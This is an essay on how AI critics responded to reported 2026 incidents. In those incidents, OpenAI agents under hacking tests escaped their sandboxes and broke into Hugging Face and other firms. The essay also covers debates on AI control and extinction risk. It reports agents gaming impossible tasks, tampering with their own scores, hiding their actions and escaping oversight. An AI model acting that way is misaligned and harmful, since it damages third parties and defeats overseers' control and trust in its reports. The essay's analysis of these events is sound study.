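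The same person reviews grant applications and had seen promising movement towards including sociotechnical research, though the funders are not named in the interview. A policy manager at a non-profit said that their organisation funds student fellowships at universities because it needs research with human participants and has no ethics board to approve it. The sums are small compared with a government programme, but they fund work that social scientists are trained to do, and they continued through the year in which two governments changed their terminology.

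## How critics responded to the AI agent break-ins of 2026

Government funding changed between 2023 and 2025. In the summer of 2026 the evidence changed instead, when the public learned within weeks that AI agents had attacked real companies. Most critics kept the same funders, employers and disciplines. Critics who also kept the same opinions may have had too much at stake to change them, but the attacks may also have had little to do with their reasons.

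### The break-ins and the warnings

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little human help. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack. They were supposed to work separately inside sealed test environments, but they got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, the company where Yacine Jernite works. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. According to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*, some of the agents' tasks were effectively impossible to complete as intended, and the agents looked for other ways to satisfy the test. Some tried to interfere with their own scores or hide what they had done.

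The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* recounts that Anthropic then disclosed four break-ins by its agents and Meta disclosed one. In September OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had also attacked a German wiki and RubyGems, a code repository that much of the software industry uses. The company called the agents' actions at RubyGems "benign". Outside investigators had uncovered many of these episodes.

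Warnings of extinction followed in September. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, told the BBC's Newsnight that this estimate was "not unreasonable". In late November Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned that people could lose control of AI that improves itself, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

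### Gebru and Bender

Emily Bender had explained her position before the attacks. Her January article, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), argued that people use the term as if it named a coherent set of technologies, and that no such set exists. In February, she and Alex Hanna discussed their book in El País (*Emily Bender y Alex Hanna*, 2026). According to the newspaper, the book argues that AI makes more mistakes than its makers admit, depends on thousands of remote workers, and gives no reason to expect an apocalypse. Bender said that language models only imitate the form of language, and that readers find meaning in the output because they automatically imagine an author who meant something by it.

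In September Bender and Gebru responded to the attacks in an MIT Technology Review essay, "Don't be fooled by this summer of AI hype". In its Turkish translation, *Bu yazın yapay zekâ abartısına aldanmayın*, they write that security experts blame OpenAI's negligence in not following basic, well-established practices. They also object to the phrase "rogue models", which they think shifts responsibility from a company to its product. They say that claims of an imminent, dangerous superintelligence have no basis in sound science or engineering and draw on transhumanism and eugenics.

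Bender's criticism had not softened by 7 November. When El Español asked her in *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026) whether the apocalyptic warnings were an economic strategy, she said yes. In her view, people who predict doom and people who predict utopia tell the same fictional story, in which companies have built all-powerful machines or are about to.

Much of Bender's position is about minds and meaning, and the attacks do not contradict that part. A program can break into a company's servers without understanding anything, as computer viruses have done for decades. But for the same reason, knowing that a program lacks a mind is little help in judging how much damage it can do.

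The attacks are harder to reconcile with her claim that the power of these systems is mainly a sales story. She wrote in 2023 that "AI doomerism is also #AIhype" because it makes the software seem almost magically powerful. In July the software was powerful enough, at one kind of task, to get past the precautions of the company that made it. OpenAI might still profit from the publicity, but the attack did happen, and the victim was another company.

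Gebru and Bender's essay explains well why AI might be good at hacking and still be poor at much else. They observe that companies concentrate on mathematics and programming partly because anyone can check the answers, which makes it easier to train a system on them. Hacking is also easy to check, since an attempt either works or fails. Rapid progress at hacking is therefore weak evidence of rapid progress at, say, running a hospital, and people can reasonably continue to doubt that AI will soon do everything. The explanation is less reassuring about harm, because so much of modern life runs on computers that an attacker could break into.

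When someone on social media asked Gebru to debunk a widely praised account of the Hugging Face attack, she replied scornfully that she hadn't spent decades on research to "waste my time to talk about the Cookie Monster not being real". She was probably mocking the idea of machines with plans of their own rather than denying the attack, which OpenAI and outside investigators both confirm. In the essay she accepts that the attack took place and disputes who was to blame.

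She made a broader argument that month, reported by the Argentine news site MDZ in *El discurso apocalíptico de la IA es una cortina de humo*. She said that politicians legislate based on press releases, that the time between a company's announcement and a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders keeps getting shorter, and that the resulting laws are badly written. In late autumn she told CNN's Paula Newton that treating AI mainly as a matter of national security does not help society. The Bulgarian news site Fakti.bg reported her concern that the conversation drifts towards hypothetical future machines and neglects discrimination, opaque decisions and the power of a few companies.

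The attacks most clearly contradict Gebru's description of these risks as "hypothetical." Her distinction between present harms and imagined future ones worked well when no AI system had escaped its developer's control and attacked anybody. Hugging Face suffered such an attack in July, so at least one form of loss of control is now a present harm. The attacks don't contradict her belief that extinction is a remote prospect, since The Nation itself notes that the agents showed no superhuman intelligence.

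The break-ins also support the argument Gebru made with Torres that general systems are hard to test. OpenAI's agents broke out during a test, which suggests that testing can be dangerous as well as incomplete. Gebru could have cited the attack as evidence for her view.

### Heidy Khlaaf on skipped precautions

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, has more direct knowledge of the company than most critics. In an interview the institute published as *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test*, she said OpenAI had sidelined "very basic engineering practices" that could have "perfectly prevented" the attack. She called it convenient for OpenAI to describe its models as having intentions, because doing so both excuses the company and advertises its product.

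Nothing in the attacks contradicts this, or AI Now's earlier work on the commercial uses of the term AGI. Khlaaf's account is specific enough for other engineers to check, and several have reached a similar conclusion. Her funding gave her no obvious reason to play the episode down either, since an attack by hundreds of agents would be a natural subject for AI Now's MacArthur grant on national security. Gebru's institute also has money from MacArthur, and she criticised the national security framing, so the two grantees were not repeating a shared position.

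Negligence explains how the agents got out, but not how dangerous such agents could become. A zoo keeper who forgets to lock a cage is to blame whether the animal is a rabbit or a tiger. Someone who thinks AI companies are habitually careless should worry more about powerful agents than someone who trusts the companies, unless she also thinks agents will never be able to do much harm. Gebru and Bender hold that second belief, or something close to it, and their dismissal of extinction risk depends on it far more than on the companies' negligence.

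### What Narayanan and Kapoor got wrong

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had offered a more detailed sceptical view, with testable predictions. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compared AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained tools under human control. They used "normal technology" as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation for how to treat it. They rejected both hopeful and frightening pictures of AI as a separate species.

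Their main reason is that inventions spread slowly. A model may improve in months, but companies must build products around it, workers must learn to use them, and institutions must change their rules. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, an interview from before the July attack, Narayanan expected these bottlenecks to spread AI's effects over decades. He also called existential threats a valid thing to worry about and said he was glad people were researching them. That is much milder than Bender's "fiction", although he had also co-written the 2023 essay that ranked extinction below more urgent risks.

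In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the forecasters at the AI Futures Project, who expect much faster change, had disputed six of the essay's claims. One was that control is enough without alignment. Control restricts what a system can do, for example by limiting its internet access and monitoring its actions, so that it does little harm even if its training has gone wrong.

On 14 September 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor published *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, a 13,000-word article about the attacks, in their newsletter. They admit three errors. They had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies are developing and testing a model. They had been "too confident that companies would take basic control precautions". They had also underestimated how unevenly AI improves, and so were surprised by how quickly it got better at hacking.

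The first of these admissions affects the core of their argument. If a product can cause harm only after it has spread through the economy, slow adoption gives society time to prepare. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face before anyone had adopted them, so none of the bottlenecks applied. The 2025 prediction about jobs and productivity may still be right, but slow adoption does not protect against a laboratory accident.

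Their view of control held up better, because OpenAI had not used the methods they recommend. They agree with Khlaaf that known precautions would have prevented this attack, but they do not consider the problem solved and warn that control will keep up with more capable agents only if companies and governments invest in it. They want companies to be liable for what their agents do. Unusually for this dispute, they also credit the safety community with keeping pressure on companies.

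Narayanan and Kapoor say the attacks support another of their predictions, the "continuity hypothesis", that dangerous behaviour will appear while it is still fairly harmless. The agents did little serious damage and were bad at covering their tracks. This evidence is limited because the public knows only about the attacks that somebody detected, so agents that hid their tracks well would be missing from the sample. OpenAI failed to notice the July attack for several days, and outsiders found some of the later ones before the company acknowledged them. Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the July attack, by contrast expects future groups of agents to hide better and is unsure that anyone will get "such a clear warning shot" again.

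No other prominent critic has published a comparable list of mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor had reasons not to, since their newsletter is named after the framework and Narayanan's slides *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the World Bank, mention a book project with Kapoor based on it. Their admissions therefore deserve more weight than their assurance that the framework remains valuable, because only the assurance helps the book.

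### The charge of denial

The Nation, a left-wing American magazine, accused progressive critics of dismissing the attacks. Its writer found a "certain logic" in the idea that companies frighten people to impress investors, since venture capital had kept flowing and both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, but could not see how Coxon was advertising a company he was denouncing as he left. The article also cites a Pew poll in which the share of American adults more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2026, so if companies are using fear as marketing, it has not made AI popular.

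This argument works well against the claim that every warning is a publicity stunt. It works less well against Bender, because the article quotes a statement she made in 2023, three years before the attacks, so she could not have been denying them. Her later interviews and the September essay are better evidence of her view of the attacks. In the essay, she and Gebru gave negligence as a reason, which deserves an answer.

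The technology newsletter Platformer had made a similar accusation in July, in *A big week for AI denialism*. Its editor, Casey Newton, opened by disclosing that his fiancé works at Anthropic. He answered three common dismissals: that the attack was marketing, that software without intentions is nothing to worry about, and that the agents were imitating science fiction from their training data. His best point is that a company can be responsible for its models without having them fully under control. He replied to the third dismissal that a self-fulfilling prophecy should make people more worried. However, the dismissals came from users of the social network Bluesky, so they are poor evidence of what scholars think, and an anonymous post calling the attack marketing is much easier to refute than Khlaaf's arguments.

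Philip Ball's article in Prospect is the fullest defence of the sceptics. He thinks the real objection to the warnings is to their framing rather than the probabilities. He argues that Coxon and Hubinger said nothing that Nick Bostrom had not said in 2014, and that journalists accepted their warnings because they assumed that people who build a technology know best where it will lead. Ball accepts that criminals could use AI to disrupt essential parts of the internet. He quotes Jack Stilgoe, a science policy researcher at University College London, who warns that rules built around "a future fantasy" distract from "the hard work of governing the technology in front of us".

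Ball is right that training a model gives nobody special insight into humanity's fate over ten years. A junior researcher's confidence is weak evidence, and so is a linguist's. But the age of the warnings matters little when some of the evidence is new. Complaining about framing also doesn't help a reader judge whether 10% is absurd or reasonable. Stilgoe's trade-off is weaker here than it was in 2023, because a law that made companies contain their agents and pay for the damage would govern technology already in use, and people who fear extinction want such laws too.

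Several commentators criticised the companies' language without dismissing the danger. Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, objected to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's description of the attack as the work of an AI civilisation. She argued that words such as "wanting" carry unstated assumptions about sentience and distract from OpenAI's human failures, and that the real danger was inadequate safeguards. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) criticised the same vocabulary and also reported that increasingly worried researchers were calling for a slowdown.

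David Karpf, a critic who writes about technology and politics, distinguishes between present AI and its promised future. The summary of *A few notes on the state of AI right now* (Karpf, 2026) begins "A.I. isn't vaporware" and goes on to say that the promised AI future is. He complains that the industry now uses one name for spam filters, its most advanced systems and things that do not exist. His distinction lets him accept that the July attack was real and still reject forecasts of superintelligence. But he needs a way to tell when a capability has moved from the promised future to the present, as autonomous hacking just has.

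### Why an opinion might stay the same

How much the attacks should have changed a critic's mind depends on what she expected beforehand. Suppose she puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1%. Because she already considers the companies careless, she would have given a break-in like July's an 80% chance if a catastrophe is on the way and a 60% chance if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the break-in raises her estimate to about 1.3%. A colleague who also started at 1% but trusted the companies to contain their agents might have put those chances at 80% and 10%. His estimate should rise to about 7.5%.

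These numbers are invented, but they match the pattern among the critics. Narayanan and Kapoor had trusted companies to take basic precautions and revised their view. Gebru, Bender and Khlaaf did not have that trust, so they could honestly treat the attacks as what they already expected. An unchanged opinion is therefore poor evidence that money or reputation kept a critic from changing it.

It is also easy to claim afterwards to have expected an event. Gebru's earlier statements hold up fairly well. She had called for companies to answer for what their systems produce and had argued that nobody could test general systems properly. But neither she nor Bender had predicted that agents would cooperate to attack another company. They had described the technology in ways that made such an event sound unlikely, and they have not said whether it surprised them.

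Incentives do not easily explain the difference between the two pairs of authors. Gebru, Bender, Narayanan and Kapoor all have a book or book project tied to their views, but only two of them published corrections. Their stakes may differ, because a book that calls AI a con leaves less room for revision than one that calls it normal. Their claims also differ in kind, and critics who avoid forecasts seldom have to admit mistakes, whatever their incentives. Events can quickly disprove the forecast that "companies will take basic precautions", but the claim that "AI is not a coherent set of technologies" could still stand after any number of break-ins.

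An attack on a company's own safeguards would be more informative if the company had used every known method of control. Negligence could not then explain the attack, and a critic who had relied on that explanation would have to revise her opinion or find another reason for it. The Indian Express reported in September that OpenAI had disclosed six more cases of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour. Anyone using them to judge the critics would need to know which happened after OpenAI had tightened its controls. Critics could also say now what would change their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor have come closest, writing that one test of their framework will be whether public anger changes the companies' behaviour.

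### Awards, books and audiences

That autumn, Gebru won the Right Livelihood Award, often called the alternative Nobel and one of the most prominent prizes of her career. Right Livelihood's *2026 Announcement* (2026) lists her among four laureates and praises her for "challenging concentrated power in artificial intelligence". The organisers scheduled the ceremony for 1 December in Stockholm, according to Right Livelihood's *2026 Award Presentation* (2026). The prize fund for all four winners is usually €200,000, according to LB.ua's *У Швеції роздали цьогорічні альтернативні нобелі серед лауреатів ші-дослідниця та правозахисниці* (2026), which cites the German broadcaster DW. An equal split would give her €50,000, a small sum compared with her institute's grants.

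The citation does not mention extinction. Right Livelihood lists "unchecked AI development" among the forces its laureates confront, but a campaigner for an AI pause would also oppose that. The prize rewards opposition to powerful companies, and Gebru could still deserve it if she came to fear extinction. However, it gives her a larger audience for everything she says, including her dismissals of extinction risk.

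Most of the other rewards came before the attacks. Scientific American's *Timnit Gebru* had already honoured Gebru as one of 28 scientists. By March 2026 her online profile described her as the author of a memoir and manifesto, *The View from Somewhere*, forthcoming from One Signal, part of the publisher Atria. In September MDZ gave the title of her forthcoming book as *Deep Unlearning*, which may be a new title for the same work. A book contract that existed in March cannot have been payment for what she said about the July attacks. It could make it harder for her to change her mind, since MDZ describes the book as the story of how the industry turned an idealist into a radical.

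Reporters had wanted sceptics for years. Bender's page at the University of Washington lists appearances on the BBC and Al Jazeera in June 2022, months before ChatGPT was released, and two documentary films from 2026, one of which she calls "terrible". Paidós published the Spanish edition of her book with Hanna in February, and both Spanish newspaper interviews mention it. September's warnings increased the demand for people to contradict them. NDTV headlined its interview with Sara Hooker with the claim that extinction was not a credible risk, although she also said that people need to talk about safety and that the conversation has to be precise.

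People who warn about existential risk have also gained an audience, and some have found new jobs. The Nation reported that two more researchers had left Anthropic and Google DeepMind for METR. On 3 September Sanders announced legislation to ban superintelligence permanently, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to propose such a ban. By late November Representative Yassamin Ansari was also demanding one.

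This changed the incentives for critics on the left. Bender and Hanna had mocked Sanders in May, when his concern about extinction could still be seen as eccentric. By the autumn, dismissing that concern meant opposing one of the country's best-known progressives and taking criticism from The Nation. Gebru had already complained by March that Sanders's supporters attacked her on X after she commented on his video about AI and privacy. She and Bender kept their position even though it had become less popular with part of their natural audience. On Bluesky the pressure ran the other way. Newton's post about agents leaving notes for one another brought him so much abuse that he wrote a column about it.
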